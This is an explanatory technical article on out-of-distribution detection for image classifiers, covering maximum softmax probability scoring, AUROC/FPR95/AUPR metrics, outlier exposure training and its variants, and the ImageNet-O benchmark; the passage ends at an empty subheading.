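# Outlier exposure and ImageNet-O: natural outliers for training and testing out-of-distribution detectors

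## How a classifier is used to detect unfamiliar images, and how detection is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. If the classes are ten kinds of animal, the network will label a photograph of a car as one of those animals. Such errors can cause harm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system that misdiagnoses a patient whose disease was missing from its training data.

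Researchers call data like the training data in-distribution (ID) and all other data out-of-distribution (OOD). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed outlier exposure, a method for OOD detection that trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a hard test of OOD detection. It contains 2,000 photographs of objects outside the classifier's classes that a standard classifier had labelled with high confidence. Both papers use the same simple detector, which needs only the classifier's output.

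### The maximum softmax probability

For each image, the last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and an image produces the logits 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Another image produces the logits 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which give probabilities of 42.6%, 31.6% and 25.8%. Both sets add up to 100% because there is no "none of these" class to take a share. The probabilities can therefore indicate that an image is unfamiliar only by how evenly they are spread across the three classes.

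In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the highest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), to judge how familiar an input is. A low MSP suggests that the input is OOD. The lowest possible MSP is one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand.

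MSP can rank images by familiarity because ordinary test images tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones, but its absolute value can be misleading. The exponential in the softmax grows so fast that modest differences between logits produce lopsided probabilities, so even meaningless inputs rarely get near-even outputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%. A classifier of small photographs of objects gave pictures of scenes an average MSP of 72%. These figures should not be read as estimates of the chance that the classifier is right.

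Turning a ranking into a decision requires a cut-off. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite covering about 40 detection methods, gives the general rule that an image x is flagged as OOD if its anomaly score S(x) ≥ λ. For the MSP detector, S(x) is the negative of the MSP, so a higher score means a less familiar image. With λ at −0.5, the detector flags every image whose top probability is 50% or less. The system then accepts the first image above as a cat and sends the second to a human or another fallback. Raising this probability cut-off catches more outliers but also causes more false alarms.

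### What makes an image unfamiliar

A semantic shift changes what an image shows relative to the training data, typically by introducing a new object class, such as the car given to the animal classifier. A covariate shift changes the image's appearance but not its class. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still label as a dog. The standard tests count this image as ID because its class is on the classifier's list. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives another example of covariate shift, a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

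The formal definitions are less settled than the examples. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label holds, and semantic shift as a change in that relation while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Taken literally, the second definition fits new objects badly, because pictures of a new object also change the distribution of inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats both shifts as acting on the inputs. Its definition of semantic shift, the appearance of classes not seen in training, is simpler and matches how people build the tests.

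Many test sets contain both shifts. Wang and colleagues note that ImageNet classifiers are commonly tested on photographs from Places, a collection of scenes that differ from ImageNet images in both subject and appearance. A detector can then score well by responding to appearance, even if it has little sensitivity to whether an image's class was missing from training.

Researchers also grade outliers by how much they resemble the training data. Near-OOD images resemble it closely. For example, triceratops is one of ImageNet's standard classes, and ImageNet-O includes pictures of T-Rex. Far-OOD images are plainly different, such as a cropped house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, defined near outliers as having only semantic shift and far outliers as also having an obvious covariate shift. This distinction is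 hard to apply to a classifier with a thousand varied classes, so version 1.5 groups ImageNet test sets by how well detectors perform on them and calls the harder sets near.

A handful of image collections recur throughout this research:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in colour, 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes that do not overlap.
- SVHN consists of colour images of house numbers at the same size, with the ten digits as classes.
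- Tiny ImageNet takes 200 ImageNet classes and shrinks the pictures to 64 pixels square, with 100,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet-1K, the usual large benchmark, has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images.
- The larger ImageNet has roughly 14 million images in some 21,000 or 22,000 classes, and papers call it ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K; *Natural Adversarial Examples* uses both names.

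For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is a near test set and SVHN is a far one. Both CIFAR sets come from the same larger image collection, so the covariate shift between them is small.

### AUROC: how often an outlier outranks a normal image

A detector's accuracy depends on the cut-off and on the mix of images, so most papers report AUROC, which depends on neither. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. The area equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID image, with ties counting half.

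For example, suppose four normal images have MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two outliers have MSPs of 0.80 and 0.50. There are eight ways to pair an outlier with a normal image, and a pair is in the right order if the outlier has the lower MSP. The outlier at 0.50 is lower than all four normal images, and the outlier at 0.80 is lower than three. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

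On this measure, the digit classifier whose confidence on noise was 91% still reached 90% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests. MSP also remains fairly competitive with later methods on hard outliers. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K tests, a standard network scored with MSP reached 76.0% on near OOD and 85.2% on far OOD. ASH, a later method that removes a large part of the network's internal activations before scoring, reached 78.2% and 95.7%, so most of the gain was on far OOD. The near and far labels do not always match the order of difficulty. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, MSP did slightly better on the near group (80.3%) than on the far group (77.8%).

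AUROC doesn't measure how far apart a detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar images are. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) simulates detectors with perfect AUROC, some with a wide gap between the two groups' scores and some with almost none. A detector with almost no gap would be a poor choice in practice, because a small error in placing the cut-off would make it misclassify many images.

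### FPR95, and the two errors that share its name

FPR95 describes a detector at one strict setting. The tester moves the cut-off until the detector gets 95% of the positive group right, then counts what share of the negative group it gets wrong. Lower is better. The trouble is that papers disagree about which group is positive. Here are 100 normal images and 100 outliers, grouped by MSP:

| MSP | Normal images | Outliers |
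|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 90 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5 | 20 |
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 75 |

If outliers are the positive class, the detector must flag 95 of them, which puts the cut-off at 0.8. It then also flags ten normal images, so FPR95 is 10% and measures false alarms. If normal images are the positive class, the detector must accept 95 of them, which puts the cut-off at 0.5. It then also accepts 25 outliers, so FPR95 is 25% and measures missed outliers. The detector and images are the same in both cases, but the most normal-looking outliers set the cut-off in the first and the strangest-looking normal images set it in the second.

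Hendrycks and colleagues, in the outlier exposure paper, and Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, treat ID as positive. Similar FPR95 figures can therefore measure different errors. Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% for MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers, meaning that 34.7% of the outliers were accepted as normal. The outlier exposure paper reports 34.9% for MSP on CIFAR-10, which is the share of normal images flagged as outliers, averaged over several outlier sets.

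*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticized studies for citing one another while switching between the two versions without comment, and labelled the versions FPR95-OOD and FPR95-ID. Papers still differ in which they use. *OODD* (2025) follows the OpenOOD grouping of test sets but treats ID as the positive class, the reverse of OpenOOD version 1.5's convention. *MorphSNN* (2026) counts ID images wrongly flagged, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD images wrongly accepted. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers therefore has to check each paper's definition first. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the groups and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

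Under either convention, testers usually measure each outlier set separately. With OOD as positive, this lets the cut-off change from one set to the next, though a deployed system can't adjust its cut-off for each set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a fixed cut-off on ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the MSP. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images and 50.9% of SVHN's house numbers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one cut-off for all test sets, chosen without looking at any of them.

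### AUPR and its moving floor

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With outliers as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of all outliers that the detector flags. A common way to approximate the area is to rank the images from most to least strange and average the precision at each outlier.

In the six-image example, the outlier at 0.50 comes first, where precision is 1/1. The normal image at 0.60 comes next, followed by the outlier at 0.80, where precision is 2/3. The average of these two precisions is 83%. If each normal image is replaced with ten copies, AUROC stays at 87.5%, since the proportion of correctly ordered pairs is the same. But ten normal images now come before the second outlier, so precision there drops to 2/12 and the average falls to 58%. The average also depends on which class is treated as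 positive. It is 95% when normal is the positive class and the original six images are ranked from most to least normal.

AUPR is used because it depends on the mix of outliers and familiar images, and in practice outliers may be rare and false alarms can outnumber them. This dependence also means that the score for guessing changes from test to test. If a detector ranks images at random, the flagged images contain, on average, the same share of positives as the whole test, wherever the cut-off falls. Precision therefore equals that share at every level of recall, and so does the AUPR. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, write this baseline as P / (P + N), for P positives and N negatives. Hendrycks and Gimpel printed it beside their results. Their AUPR of 97% for telling scene photographs from CIFAR-10 is less striking given the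 chance level of 67%, which is that high because two thirds of the images in that test were outliers.

The ImageNet-O test combines 2,000 outliers with 10,000 ImageNet validation images, 50 from each of 200 classes. Chance-level AUPR is therefore 2,000 / 12,000, or 16.67%. The outlier exposure paper also uses one outlier for every five normal images, so its chance level is the same.

Even the worst ranking scores above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that the minimum depends only on the share of positives π:

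minimum AUPR = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

The worst possible detector on ImageNet-O ranks all 10,000 normal images as more anomalous than any outlier. By the time it has flagged a fraction r of the 2,000 outliers, it has also flagged every normal image, so its precision is 2,000r / (2,000r + 10,000), or r / (r + 5). The area under its precision-recall curve from r = 0 to r = 1 is 1 − 5 ln 1.2, or about 8.8%.

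Scores on ImageNet-O can therefore range from 8.8% to 100%, and random guessing scores 16.67%. A detector that scores 16% does about as well as ranking the images at random, and one that scores 12% would do better if its ranking were reversed.

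## How outlier exposure trains a model to be unsure

Every image in a standard training set belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so ordinary training includes no images that belong to none of them. Outlier exposure adds a collection of such images, called the exposure set, and trains the network on both sets together. For images in the exposure set, the loss penalises any prediction that favours one class over another. The method relies on the resulting low confidence carrying over to kinds of outlier that the exposure set does not contain.

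### The training objective

In the outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the method in a general form that also fits tasks other than classification. Training minimises

E_{(x,y)∼D_in} [ L(f(x), y) + λ E_{x′∼D_OE} [ L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y) ] ]

Here f is the model, L is its usual loss, D_in is the training data, D_OE is the exposure set and E is an average. The number λ sets how much the outliers count. The choice of outlier loss, L_OE, depends on the detector. The loss may use the outlier alone or, for models that estimate probability densities, compare the outlier with a normal example.

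For a classifier with k classes and the MSP detector, the objective becomes

E_in[ −ln f_y(x) ] + λ E_out[ H(U; f(x′)) ], with H(U; p) = −(1/k) Σ_i ln p_i

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class y gets a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the k classes probability 1/k, to the model's prediction on an outlier. It reaches its minimum, ln k, only when the prediction is uniform. If some classes are much more common than others, the class frequencies could replace U as the target, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that U worked well enough on their data.

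Many later papers write the outlier loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence from U to the prediction equals H(U; p) minus the constant ln k, so it trains the network in the same way. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) still gave a divergence from uniform as the typical definition.

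### One fine-tuning step

Outlier exposure usually starts from a trained classifier. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), then fine-tuned a copy with outliers for 10 more. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) followed the same recipe, using 128 training images and 256 outliers in each step.

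The network computes class probabilities for all 384 images. The training program averages −ln f_y over the 128 labelled images and H(U; f) over the 256 outliers, multiplies the second average by λ (0.5 for images), and adds the result to the first average. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter this total and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

Suppose that one outlier gets a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Its loss is

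−(ln 0.91 + 9 ln 0.01) / 10 = 4.15

compared with a minimum of ln 10 = 2.30. Almost all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities. In effect, the loss penalises the network for ruling classes out.

The gradient of H(U; p) with respect to the logit of class i is p_i − 1/k, which is 0.91 − 0.1 = 0.81 for the favoured class and 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09 for each of the others. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the favoured logit and raises the other nine. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the gradients to 0.405 and −0.045. A step of size one taken directly on the logits would then shrink the gap between the favoured logit and the others from 4.51 to 4.06, and lower the confidence from 91% to about 87%.

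A labelled image with the same probabilities has the opposite effect if the favoured class is correct. Its gradient is −0.09 on the correct logit and 0.01 on each of the others, so training makes the model more confident on that image. Both kinds of image update the same weights, so the network can be confident on one kind and unsure on the other only by learning to distinguish them. Because the weights are shared, the effect of training can also spread to images outside both sets. This is the purpose of the method, but it could also harm ordinary predictions.

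### The ideal output and the density ratio

It is possible to work out what a perfectly flexible network would output if training reached the true minimum. For an image x, let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be its probability densities in the training data and the exposure set, and let p(y|x) be the chance that a training image with this appearance has class y. The contribution of x to the expected loss is

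−Σ_y a_y ln f_y(x), where a_y = p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/k

The outputs f_y must add up to 1. Minimising under this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier μ gives a_y / f_y = μ for every class, so each output is proportional to its a_y. The a_y add up to p_in(x) + λ p_out(x), and therefore

f_y(x) = [ p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/k ] / [ p_in(x) + λ p_out(x) ]

Now let r = p_in(x)/p_out(x), the density ratio, and w = r/(r + λ). The formula simplifies to f_y(x) = w p(y|x) + (1 − w)/k, a blend of the ordinary classifier's ideal answer and a uniform one. The ratio alone decides the mix. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the top probability is as follows:

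| Density ratio r | Weight w | Top probability if the class is certain | Top probability if two classes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 0.952 | 95.7% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 0.667 | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 11.8% | 10.8% |

Within each column, confidence falls as the image becomes more typical of the exposure set. The two columns also show that MSP still mixes unfamiliarity with ordinary doubt about the class. An ambiguous image that is 100 times denser in the training data than in the exposure set gets a lower MSP than a clear image that is equally dense in both.

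Any difference between the two collections affects the ratio, even one unrelated to the objects shown. The ratio is also undefined for images that neither collection could contain. The formula therefore guarantees nothing about new kinds of outlier, where the result depends on how the network generalises.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved the same formula and used it to compare outlier exposure with other losses. They considered a reject class, an extra output that the network learns to choose for outliers, and energy-based fine-tuning, which uses the overall size of the logits. In the ideal case, the probability of not being in the reject class equals w, and the energy score ranks images in the same order as w. This is also the order of the density ratio, because w rises with r. The MSP after outlier exposure instead ranks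 images by

w × [ max_y p(y|x) − 1/k ]

which combines w with the classifier's certainty about the class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which this combination fails. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, but some photographs show the side that is the same for every country. The best prediction for those photographs is uniform, so the term in brackets is zero. If the exposure set consists of poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to give them a uniform prediction too, and MSP can't separate the chips from these coins, though a reject class easily could. The problem would arise for any training set with many images that belong to the task but don't reveal their class.

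### Results on outliers absent from training

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each classifier on outlier sets not used in its training. The CIFAR classifiers trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, with the CIFAR images removed. The Tiny ImageNet classifier trained with outliers from ImageNet-22K, excluding the ImageNet-1K images.

The eight test sets for each classifier included textures, house numbers, two collections of scenes, and objects from other classes. The remaining three were synthetic: two kinds of random noise and a set of computer-drawn blobs. To choose λ, the researchers used separate validation outliers, such as training images with inverted colours or shuffled patches. They did not tune anything on the test outliers. The results are means over ten runs, and FPR95 here counts false alarms on normal images:

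| Training set | FPR95, MSP alone | FPR95, with exposure | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |

AUPR rose as well, from 59.2% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10, from 30.1% to 58.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 27.2% to 79.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

Three of the eight test sets in these averages are noise or blobs. On the five photographic test sets alone, mean FPR95 for the CIFAR-100 classifier fell from 70.0% to 53.3%, a smaller improvement than the table's averages show. The hardest of the five was the near set, CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1% and AUPR worsened slightly, from 34.3% to 32.6%. Exposure helped more in the reverse case, with a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 outliers, where FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0%.

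The Tiny ImageNet classifier had the opposite weakness. Its average FPR95 on the five photographic sets fell from 65.3% to 3.5%, but it stayed above 45% on both kinds of noise. Part of the problem was the MSP score, which uses only the largest probability, although outlier exposure trains all of them. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored the same network with H(U; p), which responds to every class, AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and mean FPR95 over all eight sets fell from 14.0% to 7.5%. The change made less difference on CIFAR-10, where mean FPR95 fell from 9.5% to 9.0%.

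The method also worked on text. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers and λ = 1. They reported FPR90, the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 90% of outliers. It fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for one of questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for one of film reviews.

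Hendrycks and colleagues also tested calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They mixed equal numbers of normal images and outliers and counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong. Before testing, they applied a standard correction, rescaling each network's logits to suit held-out training images. Exposure then cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7 to 8.2 on CIFAR-100. Since half of the test images were outliers, lower confidence on them would by itself produce much of this gain. The result is therefore only weak evidence about calibration on normal images alone.

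### Other losses for the same outliers

The outlier loss can also act on outputs other than the class probabilities. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor proposed a confidence branch, an extra output b(x) between 0 and 1 that estimates how far to trust the prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues added 0.5 × ln b(x), averaged over outliers, to the network's training loss, which pushes b towards zero on outliers. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 49.3% for the network's MSP, 38.7% for the branch and 20.8% for the branch with outlier exposure. On Tiny ImageNet, the branch alone was slightly worse than MSP, at 66.9% against 64.3%, but outlier exposure lowered its FPR95 to 20.1%.

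Hendrycks and colleagues also tried outlier exposure with a reject class and judged it less competitive than the uniform target. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared the two methods using the same network, training schedule and outliers, and found little difference overall. On CIFAR-10, the mean FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted as normal) was 15.2% with outlier exposure and 18.8% with the reject class's probability as the score. On CIFAR-100, the reject class did better, with 31.1% against 35.0% for outlier exposure.

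The difference was larger on near outliers. When CIFAR-100 images were the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the reject-class network accepted 72.0% of them using its reject probability, compared with 60.4% for a classifier that had never trained on outliers and 54.1% for one trained with outlier exposure. Scoring the reject-class network by its highest probability among the ten ordinary classes instead lowered the share it accepted to 55.2%. Recognising the exposure set was not enough here, and the classifier's uncertainty about the ordinary classes helped detect these outliers.

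A reject class also changes the network's output layer. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, reports that adding a class to a fine-tuned model disrupts the features it has learned. The researchers therefore started the reject-class model from general ImageNet weights, whereas for outlier exposure they could fine-tune the existing classifier.

#### Energy-based fine-tuning

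Softmax discards some information about the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same MSP as 14, 12 and 10. The energy score keeps this information:

E(x) = −ln Σ_i exp(z_i)

It is −4.1 for the first set of logits and −14.1 for the second. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks to give training images low energy and outliers high energy, using the loss

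max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

The first term penalises a training image only if its energy is above the limit m_in, and the second penalises an outlier only if its energy is below m_out. With the same outliers, learning rate and number of epochs as outlier exposure, this loss lowered the share of outliers accepted from 8.5% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100.

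The energy loss's advantage over outlier exposure seems to depend on the length of training. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two losses on CIFAR-10. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, FPR95 was 4.5% for energy and 7.1% for outlier exposure. When the networks trained with outliers from the start, for 100 epochs, it was 4.1% for energy and 4.0% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, training from the start gave 33.9% for energy and 31.8% for outlier exposure.

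#### Confidence control

*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) kept the uniform target but changed the measure of distance to it. Its loss sums the absolute differences |p_i − 1/k| over the k classes, where p_i is the predicted probability of class i. Another term penalises the squared difference between the network's average confidence on training images and its training accuracy, to keep it from becoming overconfident or underconfident on normal images.

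On the same eight kinds of test outlier, FPR95 fell from 9.5% with ordinary outlier exposure to 6.6% with the new loss on CIFAR-10, and from 38.5% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100. The comparison is not fully matched, because Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned for 15 and 30 epochs instead of 10. The new loss also reduced classification accuracy compared with ordinary training, from 94.7% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7% to 73.1% on CIFAR-100. Without the confidence term, accuracy dropped further, to 92.7% and 71.3%.

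#### Adaptive targets

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, question the uniform target. If the classes are cat, dog and truck and the outlier is a school bus, a uniform target gives truck and cat the same probability, even though a bus looks more like a truck. They call this loss of information over-softening and argue that it makes outliers harder to separate from normal images. Their mathematical argument gives an upper limit on the difference in average confidence between the two groups. It shows how over-softening could hurt detection but doesn't establish that it does, so the evidence for their claim comes mainly from the experiments.

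Adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE) makes the target from the network's own prediction by dividing the logits by a temperature T and applying softmax again. For logits of 4 for truck, 2 for dog and 0 for cat, the original probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At T = 4 the target is 51%, 31% and 19%, and at T = 10 it is 40%, 33% and 27%. The classes stay in the same order at any finite T, and the target approaches uniform as T goes to infinity. Training adjusts T between 1 and 10. One loss term moves the softened target towards uniform, and another moves the prediction towards the softened target.

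Wan and colleagues tested the method on the near and far groups of OpenOOD version 1.5. These figures are shares of accepted outliers, for the variant that trains T and the network together:

| Training set | Near OOD, uniform target | Near OOD, AOE | Far OOD, uniform target | Far OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |

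On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the gains were about two points. The largest improvement, on far outliers for CIFAR-100, is hard to attribute to similarities between classes. Random soft targets, which carry no information about those similarities, lowered the rate from 54.8% to 50.2%, and a fixed temperature of 4.5 gave 46.3%. Results also varied by several points between runs. The experiments therefore support using a softer target than the uniform one, but they give weaker support for the explanation that class similarities produce the gains.

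Shen and colleagues move the outlier loss from the classifier's outputs to its features, the long list of numbers that describes each image before the final layer. Their method, RecOE, learns two small sets of directions in this feature space, one to reconstruct the features of training images and one to reconstruct those of outliers. RecOE classifies a test image as OOD if the outlier directions reconstruct its features much better than the training directions do.

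### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Exposure to outliers has changed ordinary classification accuracy only slightly in most experiments, and not always for the worse. The table gives accuracy on normal test images, with the uniform target:

| Experiment | Training set | When outliers entered training | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 94.8% | 94.7% |
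| Hendrycks and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | From the start | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | From the start | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | From the start | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | From the start | 95.1% | 94.6% |
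| Wan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | From the start | 77.3% | 76.8% |

Accuracy drops only slightly, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to make the effect negligible. They used fine-tuning because training with outliers from the start takes more time and sometimes more memory, although it tended to improve both accuracy and detection in their tests. On CIFAR-10, training from the start gave an FPR95 of 6.2%, compared with 9.5% after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues later also found that models trained with outliers from the start detected outliers better than fine-tuned ones, but they classified normal images slightly worse.

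Wu and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to the gradient. Ordinary training raises only the logit of the correct class, but the uniform target raises every logit whose probability is below 1/k, as it did for nine of the ten classes in the worked example. They also argue that the uniform target pulls the features of outliers into the space between the classes, where they can mix with the features of normal images.

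Their alternative replaces the final layer with one that measures the distance from an image's features to the centre of each class, and pushes outliers away from the nearest centre. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it reached an FPR95 of 3.3% and an accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 95.1% for the network trained without outliers. The method changes both the final layer and the loss, so we can't tell from this result alone which of the proposed causes matters most. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues kept the usual final layer and switched to a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which removes the conflict between gradients. Accuracy was 95.8%, which means that much of the gain in accuracy did not require the new layer.

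## Which natural outliers make good training material

In the formula for the ideal output, a network's confidence in an image depends on how common such images are in the training data relative to the exposure set, so changing the exposure set changes what the network learns, even if the loss stays the same. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four properties of the set: its size, variety, realism and closeness to the training data. Their paper describes most of these tests in only a sentence or two and gives no error bars for them, so small differences between the figures are weak evidence.

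### Variety and size

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how the variety of outliers affects detection by exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. Average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. In the main experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. These scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones because they include CIFAR-100 as a test set, which would not be a fair test for a network exposed to it.

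The number of images probably grew along with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so ten classes contain 5,000 images and 50 contain 25,000. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report holding the total constant, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more images.

Two other results suggest that the variety of the outliers matters more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images hardly improved on plain MSP. But cutting the web collection to 50,000 images made detection only negligibly worse. CIFAR-10 shows ten kinds of object, while the web sample covers a vast range of subjects.

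Even the main experiments used only about 1% of the web collection, because fine-tuning was so short. Ten epochs over 50,000 training images, with two outliers per image, would use one million of the collection's 79 million images.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that a more diverse exposure set lowers an upper bound on the detector's error on new outliers. Lowering this upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the case for diversity still rests mainly on experiments. The paper also notes that diverse outliers are expensive to collect.

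### Realism

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried making outliers by adding noise to images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. When the outliers are noisy copies of training images, a network can reduce the loss by detecting the noise alone. A clean photograph of an unfamiliar object has no such noise, so this training doesn't lower the network's confidence when classifying it.

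Images from a generative network also did worse than real ones. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with generated outliers had an FPR95 of 37.3%, which fell to 11.8% after fine-tuning with real images.

Realistic outliers need not come from one source. For the film-review classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books. The average AUROC was similar, at 90.1% compared with 89.3% for Wikipedia, even though the two collections differ considerably in style.

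### Closeness to the training data

An exposure set can help even if it looks nothing like the training data or the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on SVHN's house numbers and exposed it to the web collection, which consists mostly of natural images. Mean FPR95 fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. It fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on a test set of icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. A preliminary test with MNIST's handwritten digits gave a smaller gain, with AUPR rising from 94.2% to 97.0%.

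House numbers are an easy case, however. All the training images show digits, so a network can reject most other images without learning much about them. The baseline was also strong before outlier exposure.

A harder case is a scene classifier trained on Places365, which has 365 scene categories. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed it to ImageNet-22K, which lowered its mean FPR95 from 63.5% to 28.2%. But on scenes from 69 categories outside the training set, FPR95 barely changed, going from 87.3% to 87.5%. Exposure to a huge and varied set did not help the network tell new kinds of scene from known ones. The CIFAR-100 classifier had a similar weakness on its near test set, CIFAR-10.

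In text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that preprocessing the outlier text to resemble the training text improved detection significantly. Without this step, the network could learn to tell the two sources apart by superficial differences. The same problem affects images.

#### A comparison of near and far exposure sets

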